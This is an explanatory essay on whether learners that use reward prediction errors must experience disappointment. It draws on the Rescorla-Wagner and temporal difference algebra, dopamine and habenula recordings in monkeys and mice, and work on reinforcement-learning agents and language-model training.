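# Is disappointment unavoidable for agents that learn from prediction errors?

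## What prediction errors are and what it would mean for disappointment to be unavoidable

A prediction error is the difference between the reward a learner receives and the reward it expected. The error is positive when the reward is better than expected and negative when it is worse. Animals, people and some computer programs learn by adjusting their expectations in response to these errors. In people, a negative error often brings the unpleasant feeling of disappointment, and a century of experiments suggests something similar in other mammals. It is an open question whether a learner could work this way without the unpleasant feeling.

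A monkey has learned, over many trials, to expect ten drops of juice whenever a light comes on. One day the light comes on and six drops arrive. Six drops are good for a thirsty monkey, and would have been a pleasant surprise if it had expected two, but they are four fewer than it predicted. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010) reports from recordings in monkeys that the same amount of reward raises the activity of dopamine neurons (midbrain cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine) when it exceeds the prediction and lowers it when it falls below.

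How the monkey feels about the six drops matters to people who want to replace suffering with degrees of wellbeing. In *The Imperative To Abolish Suffering* (2019), the philosopher David Pearce proposes using biotechnology to replace disappointment with "information-sensitive dips in well-being". If learning from a shortfall requires a state that feels bad, the plan either fails or produces creatures that cannot learn from shortfalls.

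### The learning rule

Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, defines the prediction error as the value of the received reward minus the value of the predicted one. The expectation is the learner's current estimate of the reward to come, and the simplest rule for correcting it comes from the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, who published it in 1972:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × prediction error

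The learning rate is a number from 0 to 1 that sets what fraction of each prediction error is added to the expectation. A learner with a rate of 0 never changes its estimate, and one with a rate of 1 expects whatever it got last time. Experimenters usually infer the rate from behaviour. For example, *The Human Centromedial Amygdala Contributes to Negative Prediction Error Signaling* estimated a learning rate for each volunteer from their responses as they learned which cues came before which liquids.

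Suppose the monkey starts by expecting 10 drops, has a learning rate of 0.5, and gets rewards of 6, 8, 10 and then 8 drops.

| Trial | Expectation before | Reward | Prediction error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | −4 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | +2 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | −1 | 8.5 |

Eight drops match the expectation on trial 2 and produce no error. Ten drops, which had been the norm, exceed the expectation on trial 3 and raise it, so eight drops fall short on trial 4.

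If the monkey had kept getting six drops, the errors would have been −4, −2, −1, −0.5 and so on, approaching zero as its expectation fell towards six. With a learning rate of 0.1, they would have been −4, −3.6, −3.24 and so on, and would have taken far longer to approach zero. A low learning rate has an advantage, though, because a single lucky or unlucky trial hardly changes the estimate.

In temporal difference learning, a more elaborate version of the rule, the learner compares outcome and prediction at every moment, not just once per trial. Schultz explains that late juice therefore produces a negative error when it was due and a positive one when it arrives, so a learner can have a negative error even when it gets all the juice it expected. The amount of juice is also only a stand-in for what it is worth to the animal. In Schultz's monkeys, the same prediction error of 0.15 millilitres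 drew a larger dopamine response in the range of amounts where the animal's choices between gambles suggested that it valued extra juice more.

The rule has no term for feeling. *Stimulus-Dependent Adjustment of Reward Prediction Error in the Midbrain* applies it to people who received either juice, coded as 1, or tasteless saliva, coded as 0. The calculation would be the same if the 1s and 0s stood for rainy and dry days.

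### Disappointment, regret and frustration

Disappointment is a negative reaction to an outcome that is worse than expected. Regret is a negative reaction to learning that another choice would have turned out better. *Once bitten, twice shy*, a paper on regret and switching between options, distinguishes the two by whether people compare the outcome with what a different choice would have brought (regret) or with a better result that the same choice might have brought (disappointment).

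A player picks a game that pays $6 or $10 with equal odds, so the average payoff is $8. If it pays $6, the player is disappointed. If it pays $10, the prediction error is +2, but the player may well feel regret on finding out that the game at the next table would have paid $20. Because regret can follow a positive prediction error, evidence that people feel it does not alone show that getting less than expected feels bad. A learner with only one option has nothing to regret but can still get less than it expected.

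Researchers use "disappointment" slightly inconsistently. In the same game, a payout of 6 is 2 short of the average but 4 short of the better result that might have come up. In a two-outcome gamble like this one, the two measures have the same direction, because the lower prize is always below the average, but they differ in size.

Animal researchers use the term "frustration." The psychologist Abram Amsel defined it as "a temporary state" that results when a response goes unrewarded although the animal expected a reward (quoted in Papini, Penagos-Corzo and Pérez-Acosta, 2019, *Avian Emotions*). *Frustrative nonreward*, a review by Green, Leibenluft and colleagues (2026), widens the triggers to include rewards that are smaller or later than expected, or out of reach. Being stuck in traffic on the way to dinner counts as a trigger, even though dinner is still available.

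Green and colleagues also distinguish reward downshift from frustration. In a reward downshift, the experimenter omits, reduces or delays a reward in a setting where the animal has learned to expect better. Frustration is the animal's reaction. Older work used one term for both, which makes it easy to treat every cut in reward as frustrating by definition, without checking whether the animal minds.

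They add that an animal expecting nothing and getting nothing has no reason to be frustrated, and that frustration arises only when the gap between the expected and obtained reward is large enough to provoke an emotional response. On that account, the −1 on trial 4 might change the monkey's estimate and do nothing else.

### Three claims in one

"Disappointment is unavoidable" covers at least three claims. The first is that an agent that learns from prediction errors must sometimes get less than it expects. The second is that getting less than expected is aversive, meaning that it produces a state with negative valence. Valence is how good or bad a state feels to whoever has it, or the functional equivalent where feeling is in doubt. The third and strongest claim is that a shortfall stays aversive even if everything the learner ever receives is good.

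Negative errors can be inevitable without being aversive. A spreadsheet that computes the table above produces errors of −4 and −1, and there is no reason to think the spreadsheet experiences them as unpleasant. The sign alone doesn't show whether an error is unpleasant. The study of cues and liquids used both pleasant and unpleasant tastes, and the researchers tracked the anticipation of whichever liquid was not neutral. When that liquid was the unpleasant one and failed to come, the error was negative even though the volunteer had been spared a bad taste.

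It is also possible for shortfalls to be aversive in general and yet not in a life where all outcomes are good. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that valence depends on both the reward itself and the surprise:

valence = reward + weight × prediction error

Zero is the neutral point. If the weight on the prediction error is 1, a monkey that expects ten drops and gets none ends up at 0 − 10 = −10, which is aversive. A monkey that expects ten and gets six ends up at 6 − 4 = +2, which is worse than if it had received ten but still above neutral. If its rewards always lie between six and ten, and its expectations therefore do too, it never drops below neutral. With a weight of 2, the same six drops give 6 − 8 = −2. A weight of 1.5 would put the monkey exactly at neutral.

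The claim about good outcomes depends on how much weight a particular mind gives the comparison relative to the outcome itself, which is an empirical question. Schultz at one point takes the extreme position that wellbeing comes from reward relative to the current state, not from its absolute value. If that were the whole truth, the first term would drop out of the formula and every shortfall would be worse than neutral, however good the reward. But elsewhere in the same paper, Schultz would always choose a good piece of chocolate, even if it was no better than predicted, and notes that several brain regions signal reward even when it is expected. These remarks seem to fit a sum of two terms better.

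Human reports give some evidence, but it is ambiguous. *Decision-Making Dysfunctions of Counterfactuals in Depression* describes a study of "disappointing wins", in which people won money but could have won more. They reported positive and negative feelings at the same time. A gain therefore doesn't always prevent a negative feeling, but these reports don't show whether the state as a whole was below neutral. The illustrative formula can't represent mixed feelings because it gives only one number.

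Even a creature that finds every shortfall painful can learn for a while without being disappointed. If it starts out expecting nothing and gets 6, 8 and then 10 drops, its prediction errors with a learning rate of 0.5 are +6, +5 and +4.5. It learns from all three errors, and none of them is a shortfall.

The claim that agents that learn from prediction errors must feel disappointment is also ambiguous. It could mean that no possible learner could avoid disappointment, or only that animals with brains like ours can't. Experiments on rats can provide evidence about the second claim. They can refute the first if some animal turns out to learn from shortfalls without minding them, but they can't establish it, because it covers all possible learners.

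### How researchers judge that a state is aversive

Papini and colleagues state plainly that nobody has access to an animal's subjective experience, so researchers have to rely on behaviour and physiology. They use a handful of tests, each of which can go wrong.

- Avoidance. An animal stays away from places or cues that it associates with the state. This can miss the difference between a bad option and a merely less good one, because an animal that leaves six drops for ten would behave in the same way.
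- Working to escape. An animal that spends effort to get away gives stronger evidence than one that drifts off. But Green and colleagues argue that frustration serves to push animals towards other sources of food, and from the outside a search for something better can look a lot like flight.
- Stress hormones. Reward downshifts raise corticosterone, the main stress hormone in rats. So does some fun. Leuner, Glasper and Gould (2010), in *Sexual Experience Promotes Adult Neurogenesis in the Hippocampus*, found that sex initially raised stress hormones in male rats, and they called it a "rewarding stressor".
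- Drugs that reduce anxiety. If such a drug weakens the reaction to a cut in reward, the reaction presumably involved something like anxiety. The test can miss the first moments: in experiments that Green and colleagues review, several of these drugs did nothing in a rat's first session with a weaker sugar solution and worked in the second.
- Self-report. People can simply say how they feel. Animals and infants can't, and a single rating from bad to good can hide a mixture.

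Like hormones, many behavioural and physiological measures are probably good indicators of arousal, meaning how worked up an animal is, but poor indicators of whether the state is pleasant or unpleasant, according to *Measuring emotional processes in animals*. Agreement between tests helps most when they fail in different ways. A racing heart and a burst of corticosterone can both come from excitement, so seeing both tells us little more than seeing one. A burst of corticosterone is better evidence of an unpleasant state if the animal is also working to get out of the box.

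Most of these tests also don't establish the claim about good outcomes. They show only that one state is worse than another, or that an animal whose reward was cut reacts differently from one that never had more. The claim requires a state that is worse than neutral, and an animal can prefer ten drops to six without six being bad. A sharper test would be whether the animal chooses no reward over the reduced one.

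In 1928, in the psychologist Edward Tolman's laboratory, monkeys that expected a piece of banana found lettuce instead and rejected it, though they would ordinarily accept lettuce. Some became aggressive towards the experimenter. Their refusal suggests that lettuce in place of banana was worse than nothing to them. But they might also have found the lettuce mildly good and left it in the hope of getting the banana.

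## What the mathematics says about worse-than-expected outcomes

Each pleasant surprise raises the learner's expectation, and a higher expectation is harder to exceed. The learning rule therefore limits how much pleasant surprise a learner can have over a lifetime, and a few lines of algebra give the limit.

### Why prediction errors cancel out

Rearranging the rule gives the prediction error on a single trial:

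prediction error = (new expectation − old expectation) / learning rate

Now add up the errors over many trials. The new expectation on one trial is the old expectation on the next, so every expectation except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is

sum of prediction errors = (final expectation − first expectation) / learning rate

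The monkey in the previous section had errors of −4, 0, +2 and −1, which add up to −3. Its expectation fell from 10 to 8.5, and dividing that change of −1.5 by the learning rate of 0.5 also gives −3.

Suppose that the rewards and the first expectation all lie between 6 and 10. Each new expectation is a weighted average of the old one and the latest reward, so it stays in that range, and the final expectation can differ from the first by at most 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, each error changes the expectation by a tenth of the error's size, so the errors can't add up to more than +40 or less than −40, however many trials there are. The average error is therefore at most 0.4 in either direction after 100 trials and at most 0.004 after 10,000.

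Suppose a game pays 6 or 10 with equal odds, and a learner starts with an expectation of 8 and a learning rate of 0.1. Its expectation fluctuates around 8 but always stays between 6 and 10, so every payout of 6 produces a negative error and every payout of 10 a positive one. Over 1,000 plays it will have about 500 of each, averaging −2 and +2. The positive and negative errors each add up to roughly 1,000 in size, and the two totals can't differ by more than 20.

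Experience doesn't eliminate worse-than-expected outcomes. Suppose a game pays 6 or 10 with equal probability. If the learning rate shrinks over time, the learner's expectation settles at exactly 8, which is the average payout and as good an estimate as anyone could make. The learner still gets 2 less than it expected every time the game pays 6. A learner that adjusts three times as far for bad news as for good settles around 7 instead. Its errors are then about −1 and +3, so its shortfalls are smaller, but they still occur on half the plays.

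The argument needs a ceiling on rewards. Rewards that rise forever can produce positive errors forever.

### Errors about the future

So far the learner has compared each reward only with its expectation of that same reward. The temporal difference error also takes in what the learner thinks will happen afterwards:

error = reward + discount factor × new estimate − old estimate

Here the learner estimates all the reward still to come. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the learner gives to reward one step later.

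Suppose a monkey hears a sound that always precedes juice. Then a light comes on, green before ten drops and red before six, with equal odds. The juice follows within seconds, so the discount factor can be 1. After the sound, the monkey's estimate is 8 drops. If the light is red, the estimate falls to 6 before any juice has arrived, and the error is 0 + 6 − 8 = −2. When the six drops come, the error is 6 + 0 − 6 = 0. The negative error still occurs, but at the light instead of the juice.

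Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define the happiness of a reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards, as its prediction error at each moment. They leave aside whether such a program experiences anything. They equate reward with pleasure and distinguish it from happiness, partly because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the learner's problem in any way that matters, so a sensible measure of happiness shouldn't change much either.

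They split the error into two parts. The payout is the reward minus the reward that the learner expected. The good news, which can be negative, is the change in the learner's estimate of later rewards. In their example, a passenger on a budget airline gets a free drink just as the crew announces that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the news is so bad that the passenger is unhappy overall. In the monkey's case, the error at the red light consists entirely of news.

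Each part can come from luck or from pessimism. Luck is how far the outcome lies above or below the true average. Pessimism is how far the learner's expectation lies below the true average. If a player expects 7 from the game that pays 6 or 10, the errors break down like this:

| Payout | Prediction error | Luck | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| 6 | −1 | −2 | +1 |

Luck averages out to zero. Pessimism doesn't, but it disappears as the player learns the true average.

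Their Proposition 5 shows that an agent that knows its world has an expected happiness, or average prediction error, of zero. Such an agent's estimate in every situation equals the average of the reward plus the discounted next estimate. The error is the reward plus the discounted next estimate, minus the current estimate, so it averages to zero. This is stronger than the result about lifetime sums because it holds in each situation separately. If a set of errors averages to zero, either all of them are zero or at least one is negative. A learner with accurate estimates must therefore sometimes have negative errors wherever chance affects its reward.

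Shortfalls also occur where they are easy to overlook. Suppose a monkey is waiting for the sound, which has a one-in-ten chance of coming each second, is worth 8 drops, and is discounted by a factor of 0.9 per second. The accurate estimate while waiting is then about 3.79. When the sound comes, the error is about +3.41. Each second of silence brings an error of about −0.38, and on average these negative errors exactly cancel the positive one.

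The proposition doesn't limit how often negative errors occur or how large they are. If a game pays 10 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing, a player who expects the average, 9, usually has an error of +1 and occasionally one of −9. If the game pays 10 only once in ten plays, the average is 1, and the errors are occasionally +9 and usually −1. Green and colleagues argue that only a large enough shortfall provokes frustration. If they are right, a world with many tiny shortfalls could be much better for its inhabitants than one with a few big ones, even though the errors average zero in both.

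In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) derives a version of the lifetime sum for temporal difference errors. If the estimates stay fixed or change slowly, the expected sum of all future errors, each discounted by how far in the future it occurs, equals the true value of the learner's situation minus its estimated value. The terms in between cancel, as they did under the simple rule. The expected total is therefore negative for a learner that overestimates the value of its situation, positive for one that underestimates it, and zero for one that estimates it accurately.

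Gershman proposes that learners might choose their goals by the expected sum of their prediction errors, favouring goals at which they will do better than they expect. One attraction is that such a learner would find it hard to cheat by deciding to find everything rewarding, because its estimates would rise to match and the expected sum would go to zero.

Daswani and Leike also consider an agent that knows the best way to act but sometimes acts differently. They prove that its expected happiness is at most zero (Proposition 6). Suppose one game pays 8 on average and another pays 5, and a player who knows this still picks the worse game one time in ten. The player's estimate assumes best play, so it is 8, but the true average is 7.7, which makes the average error −0.3. Learners often behave like this because they have to try apparently worse options to discover whether one of them has improved.

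This result depends on which estimate the outcome is compared with. Daswani and Leike use the estimate from before the player chose, and conclude that Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of the best behaviour while following some other behaviour, will be unhappy even after it has learned everything. But Q-learning corrects its estimates with a different error, which compares the outcome with the estimate for the chosen action. A player who knowingly picks the worse game expects 5 from it and gets 5 on average, so that error averages zero. Proposition 6 seems to describe the loss from knowingly choosing the worse game more than a disappointment.

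### Making every reward positive

Suppose someone adds 100 to every payout, so that the game pays 106 or 110. Once the player's expectation rises to 108, the errors are −2 and +2 again. Subtracting 10 from the original payouts instead makes the game pay −4 or 0, and the errors are the same once the expectation reaches −2. Prediction errors can therefore be identical in a game that only gives prizes and one that only gives penalties.

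The same holds for temporal difference errors in a continuing task, one that never ends. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) note in *Reward Centering* that adding a constant to every reward raises every estimate by the constant divided by (1 − discount factor). With a constant of 100 and a discount factor of 0.9, every estimate rises by 1,000. The error gains 100 from the reward and 900 from the discounted estimate for the next state, and loses 1,000 from the estimate for the current state, so it does not change. The learner's preferences also stay the same because the estimates for all its options rise by the same amount.

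The player gains from the increase only once. While the expectation climbs from 8 to 108, the errors add up to a net gain of about 100 / 0.1 = 1,000. After about forty plays, the lower payout starts to fall short of the expectation again.

Multiplying every payout by 0.01 shrinks the errors from −2 and +2 to −0.02 and +0.02, and the player's choices needn't change. Daswani and Leike would say that the player is still unhappy half the time, because they think the sign of an error is meaningful but its size can't be compared between agents.

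The claim that a constant makes no difference needs two qualifications. The first is that a constant can affect how an agent learns on the way to its final behaviour. Naik and colleagues found that standard learning programs did much worse when all the rewards were shifted by a constant, while programs that subtracted the average reward from each reward were unaffected. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) explains why the direction of the shift matters. Adding a positive constant is equivalent to starting with lower expectations, so the learner sticks to what it has already tried, while subtracting one is equivalent to starting with higher expectations, which makes the learner try more things. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, subtracting a constant helped the program learn much faster.

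The other qualification concerns tasks that the learner can end. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, notes that if a learner's life has a fixed length, adding a constant to every reward raises the total for every plan equally and can't affect which plan is best. But if the learner can shorten its life, it has a reason to do so when the rewards are negative and to keep living when they are positive. A program that loses 1 point for every step in a maze does best by leaving as quickly as possible, but if 2 points are added to the reward for each step, it does best by never leaving.

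### Ways of avoiding negative errors

The creature in the previous section that started out expecting nothing went three trials without a negative error. If the reward is certain and never changes, a learner with low expectations can avoid negative errors forever. For example, if it expects 6 and always gets 10, its errors shrink towards zero but never turn negative. It will have a negative error if the reward is cut to less than it has come to expect.

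When payouts are uncertain, expecting the worst case prevents disappointment only until a payout exceeds it. A player of the original game who starts by expecting the minimum payout of 6 can't be disappointed on the first play. If the game pays 10, the error is +4 and the expectation becomes 6.4. If it then pays 6, the error is −0.4. From then on, every payout of 6 is a shortfall, because the payout of 10 has permanently raised the expectation above the minimum. The player could keep expecting 6 only by not learning from that payout.

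A compromise is to learn slowly. The player's estimate starts at 6 and eventually reaches about 8, so the errors add up to about +20 with a learning rate of 0.1 and about +200 with a rate of 0.01. The slow learner gets ten times as much net pleasant surprise, but spends hundreds of plays relying on an estimate that is too low. Gershman likewise notes that learners that seek positive errors could inflate them by learning slowly, but would get less reward.

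A learner can also avoid disappointment by refusing new information. If its estimates are inflated, it can expect new information to produce negative errors, and Gershman suggests that this may be why some people avoid such information. People at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, tend both to underestimate their risk and to avoid genetic testing.

Daswani and Leike consider a permanently pessimistic learner, whose estimate for every situation is fixed below the value of receiving the worst possible reward forever. If the worst reward is 6 and the discount factor is 0.9, that value is 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60. A learner whose estimate is always 50 then has an error of at least 6 + 0.9 × 50 − 50 = +1 at every step. But it rates every situation the same, so it has no basis for choosing between them, and Daswani and Leike say it wouldn't take any sensible actions.

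Milder pessimism can also reduce reward. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, describe a learner with two options that give rewards of 0.1 and 1. It starts by expecting 0 from both and always picks the option with the higher estimate. If its first pick, made at random, is the 0.1 option, that estimate rises above 0 and the learner never tries the other one. All its prediction errors are positive, but it permanently misses nine tenths of the available reward.

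Rashid and colleagues get a learner whose estimates start at 0 to explore by adding a bonus to each option's estimate. The bonus shrinks each time the learner tries that option. Suppose there are two options, and each bonus starts at 2 and halves after the first try. The learner rates both options at 2 and tries the one that pays 0.1. That option's estimate rises to 0.1 and its bonus falls to 1, so its rating drops to 1.1 and the learner tries the other option next. The reward was better than the estimate of 0 but worse than the optimistic rating that led the learner to try the option.

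Example 8 in Daswani and Leike's paper shows that pessimism can even reduce happiness as they define it. A learner can stay where it is and get 0 forever, or get −1 for moving to a place where it can get 2 at every step. A slightly pessimistic learner never moves, and its prediction errors are all zero. A slightly optimistic one moves, and its errors are about −1, then +2, +1.9, +1.8 and so on. With their learning rate of 0.1 and discount factor of 0.5, the positive errors add up to about 40. Anyone willing to sum good and bad moments would probably judge the optimist happier overall, but Daswani and Leike call this arguable because the optimist has a moment of unhappiness that the pessimist never has.

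Some learners adjust how likely they are to choose an option by comparing the reward with a reference level, the baseline, without estimating the value of each option. A reward above the baseline makes the choice more likely in future, and a reward below it makes the choice less likely. If the baseline were lower than any possible reward, no reward would count as a shortfall. But *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that low baselines make learners commit early, because whatever they choose becomes more likely to be chosen again. The baseline that minimises random noise in the updates can leave a learner stuck on a worse option, while some larger baselines keep it trying other options and guarantee that it finds the best one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that one method of this kind can reliably reach the best behaviour when the baseline is the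 reward the learner expects, which means that any worse-than-expected reward falls below the baseline.

A learner might also keep accurate estimates and relabel the signal. Suppose it adds 5 to every prediction error, so that a payout of 6 produces a signal of about +3 and a payout of 10 about +7. If it raises its estimate when the signal is above 5 and lowers it when the signal is below 5, it learns exactly as before without ever using a negative signal. This resembles Pearce's information-carrying dips in wellbeing. Relabelling doesn't remove shortfalls, though, because the payout of 6 is still less than the learner expected.

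### Learning from successes, counts and probabilities

Developers of language models have tried training them only on their successes. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared two ways of training the same small model on counting problems with one correct answer. One method kept only the correct attempts and trained the model to imitate them. The other, GRPO, had the model attempt each problem eight times and scored each attempt against the average of the eight. If six are right and two are wrong, the average is 0.75, so each right answer scores +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75 (before rescaling). The eight scores add up to zero, as the errors of an accurate learner do on average. If all eight are right, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

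On new problems, the model trained with GRPO got 77.8% right. The model trained only on successes got 66.9%, no better than the 67.3% it scored before training. Chaudhry tuned the successes-only method over 27 training runs with different settings but tried only one recipe for GRPO. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of negative scores, because GRPO drew fresh attempts from the improving model at each of 300 steps, while the other method used the original model's attempts. Refreshing those attempts over three rounds closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. The experiment also covered only one kind of problem.

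*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern on other models. Models trained only on successes improved faster at first, but their answers quickly became less varied and their progress stalled. Models trained with GRPO kept improving and overtook them. Learning without a negative signal is possible, but it worked less well in these experiments.

Other learners can learn without computing a prediction error. One could keep a tally of payouts and use their average as its estimate. After three 10s and one 6, the average is 9. If the next payout is 6, the average falls to 8.4. The learner never subtracted an expectation from a reward, but its estimate still fell by 0.6, which is one fifth of the 3-point shortfall. The learning rule with a rate of 1/5 would make the same change.

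A learner could instead track probabilities. Suppose a game pays either 10 or 6, and the learner doesn't know whether it is generous, paying 10 three times out of four, or stingy, paying 10 one time in four. The generous version averages 9 and the stingy one 7. If the learner thinks both equally likely, it expects 8. A payout of 10 raises the probability of the generous version to 75% and the expectation to 8.5, while a payout of 6 lowers the expectation to 7.5.

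The two possible changes in the learner's estimate must cancel on average. If the learner could predict that its estimate would rise on average, it should have raised it already. The same is true of any learner that uses its information consistently, however it works. If it might get good news, it might also get bad news, so its estimate must sometimes go down, even if it has no signal that represents the bad news as a negative number.

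### From negative errors to feelings

An accurate learner in an uncertain world will sometimes get less reward than it predicted, even if every outcome is good. These negative prediction errors don't imply that the learner ever feels bad.

The player who gets 106 or 110 is unhappy on half the plays by Daswani and Leike's definition. Under the illustrative formula in the previous section, where valence is the reward plus a weighted prediction error, a payout of 106 with a weight of 1 gives a valence of 106 − 2 = 104, far above neutral. The definition and the formula use the same error of −2, and the learning rule gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

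Tomasik considers it absurd that the difference between happiness and suffering could depend on whether a program's numbers have minus signs. That is a reason not to treat the extra 100 points as an improvement merely because they make the payouts positive. They would be an improvement if something in the player responded to the size of the reward as well as to the surprise. A program that uses rewards only to calculate prediction errors stops responding to the extra points once it has learned to expect them. Animals may well keep responding, since several of their brain regions signal rewards that they fully expected.

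## Brain recordings and brain stimulation when an expected reward fails to come

Experimenters can record negative prediction errors in animals' brains and imitate them. They can measure which cells change their activity when an expected reward fails to arrive, and switch some of those cells on or off to see whether the animal learns from the change or tries to escape it. The recordings are good evidence that brains calculate shortfalls in reward. The evidence that shortfalls are unpleasant comes mostly from switching cells on or off, and those experiments are harder to interpret than they look.

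### The dopamine dip

Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described the classic result in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). An unexpected drop of juice made a monkey's dopamine neurons fire in a burst. Once the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, the burst followed the cue instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to come, the neurons' firing fell below its resting rate at about the time the juice was due.

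That fall is the dopamine dip. No juice reaches the monkey at that moment, so the dip must come from the monkey's prediction, which must include when the juice was due.

The dip is also small. According to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, the bursts last one or two hundred milliseconds, and the dips are brief too. A dopamine neuron at rest fires around five times a second, so a 200-millisecond pause removes about one spike. Presumably the signal only becomes clear when many neurons pause together.

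Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, produced dips in dopamine without any real reward. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light from an implanted optical fibre. After a certain smell, the light activated dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens on 75% of trials. The nucleus accumbens is part of the striatum, the main region to which dopamine neurons send their signals. They matched the light's strength to the effect of a drop of water. Over time the five mice developed a burst at the smell and a dip when the light failed to come. Both were small, about 5% of the size of the response to an unexpected drop of water.

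The team then looked for the cells that do the subtraction. D1 neurons, a type of striatal neuron, had come to respond to the smell and stayed active while the mouse waited, much like the learner's estimate in the temporal difference formula. So the team activated D1 neurons in untrained mice, using seven different patterns. Dopamine rose briefly when the activity started and fell when it stopped, and stronger stimulation produced larger changes. The formula predicts the same changes. For example, if the estimate drops from 8 to 0 and no reward arrives, the error is 0 + 0 − 8 = −8.

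Dopamine also sat slightly below baseline during steady stimulation, as the theory predicts. The team inferred a discount factor of about 0.53 per second from the neurons' responses. If the estimate stays at 8, the error over one second is 0.53 × 8 − 8 = −3.76. The waiting monkey in the previous section had the same kind of loss during each second of silence.

These mice had no reason, in the ordinary sense, to expect anything when the D1 stimulation stopped, but their dopamine still fell. The brain can therefore produce the error signal with fairly simple wiring, even when the animal hasn't been hoping for anything. Campbell and colleagues didn't test whether the mice found this unpleasant. In the experiment with smells, some mice developed the dopamine responses without any detectable change in how they moved after the smell.

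### Dips that arrive late, and a rival account

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which thirsty mice heard a short tone that was followed by sugar water half the time. In the six mice whose dopamine could be analysed, a dopamine response to the tone emerged after 25 ± 4 unrewarded trials, but dips emerged only after 107 ± 15. At about 25 unrewarded trials a day, the dips came more than three days later. This delay suggests that the dip isn't the brain's only way of registering a shortfall, because if it were, it should appear as soon as the animal expects a reward.

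Standard temporal difference models have trouble explaining this. In those models, a tone that excites dopamine neurons has acquired value, so omitting the reward after it should produce a negative error straight away. If value spreads back gradually from the reward to the tone, the dip should even appear before the response to the tone.

Burke and colleagues prefer a model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), in which the animal learns by looking backwards. When a reward arrives, it asks how often that cue came before such rewards, and then uses Bayes' rule to turn the answer into a forecast:

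chance of reward given cue = chance of cue given reward × (rate of rewards / rate of cues)

Suppose a mouse hears 50 tones in an hour and gets 25 rewards, each after a tone. The chance that a tone preceded a reward is 1, and rewards are half as common as tones. The forecast chance of a reward after a tone is therefore 1 × 25/50 = 50%. In this model, a missing reward becomes a meaningful event only once the link between tone and reward is strong enough, which would explain the late dips. The model also predicts that a mouse learns more from each reward when rewards are further apart. Mice that waited ten minutes between trials did learn in about 9 trials, compared with 94 for mice that waited one minute.

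An ANCCR learner's forecast still falls after unrewarded tones, because each one makes tones more common relative to rewards. The forecast also fell for the learner that kept a tally of rewards, but for an ANCCR learner the dip no longer has to be the signal that lowers it.

Researchers haven't settled which account is right. Burke and colleagues accept that a temporal difference model might fit if the animal learned the timing of the reward only after learning that the tone predicts it. Until the animal learns when to expect the reward, there is no definite moment for a dip. Uchida's laboratory, which also produced the circuit study, gave mice extra rewards in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Unannounced extra rewards weakened both licking and the dopamine response to the cue, while extra rewards that had their own cue did not.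 The researchers concluded that these results conflict with ANCCR and fit a temporal difference model that properly represents the waiting time between trials. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, told Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, that the circuit study doesn't "totally rule out" ANCCR.

The delay before the dopamine dip appeared may matter more to the question of disappointment than the dispute does. The mice began to lick in response to the tone after about 87 trials, only half of them rewarded. So they were expecting sugar water, and failing to get it half the time, well before the experimenters could detect a dip. If those early failures were unpleasant, the unpleasantness probably didn't depend on a dip in the accumbens, where the team measured dopamine. But the sensor may have missed a weaker dip, because dopamine neurons already fire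 so slowly that their firing can't drop much.

### The habenula

Much of the dip seems to come from the lateral habenula, a small structure near the centre of the brain found in animals from zebrafish to humans. *Lateral habenula as a source of negative reward signals in dopamine neurons* (2007), by Masayuki Matsumoto and Okihide Hikosaka, showed that when monkeys got no reward, habenula neurons became more active before dopamine neurons became less active. Habenula neurons quieten dopamine neurons mainly by exciting a group of inhibitory cells in the midbrain, the rostromedial tegmental nucleus.

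*Habenula lesions reveal that multiple mechanisms underlie dopamine prediction errors* describes recordings from dopamine neurons in mice whose habenula had been destroyed. The neurons' activity dipped much less than usual when an expected reward failed to come, but air puffs, which mice dislike, still inhibited the neurons normally. So missing rewards and air puffs inhibit dopamine neurons by at least partly separate routes.

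The human habenula shows a similar bias. In *Habenula–ventral tegmental area functional coupling and risk aversion in humans*, brain scans showed that habenula activity followed negative prediction errors (P = 0.016) and not positive ones (P = 0.571). Activity in the ventral tegmental area, the part of the midbrain that contains many of the dopamine neurons, followed positive errors and not negative ones. The habenula is only about 30 cubic millimetres, which makes it difficult to scan, and a P value of 0.016 is modest evidence. The result doesn't show how the volunteers' moods changed.

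The habenula as a whole responds to many kinds of bad event. In *Learning shapes the aversion and reward responses of lateral habenula neurons*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2017) found that bitter tastes, pain and attacks by other mice all strongly excited it, and that sugar inhibited it. In *Aversive stimuli drive hypothalamus-to-habenula excitation to promote escape behavior*, foot shocks and air puffs excited it as mice fled. Recordings like these do not establish that the brain treats a missing reward as just another unpleasant event, like a mild shock.

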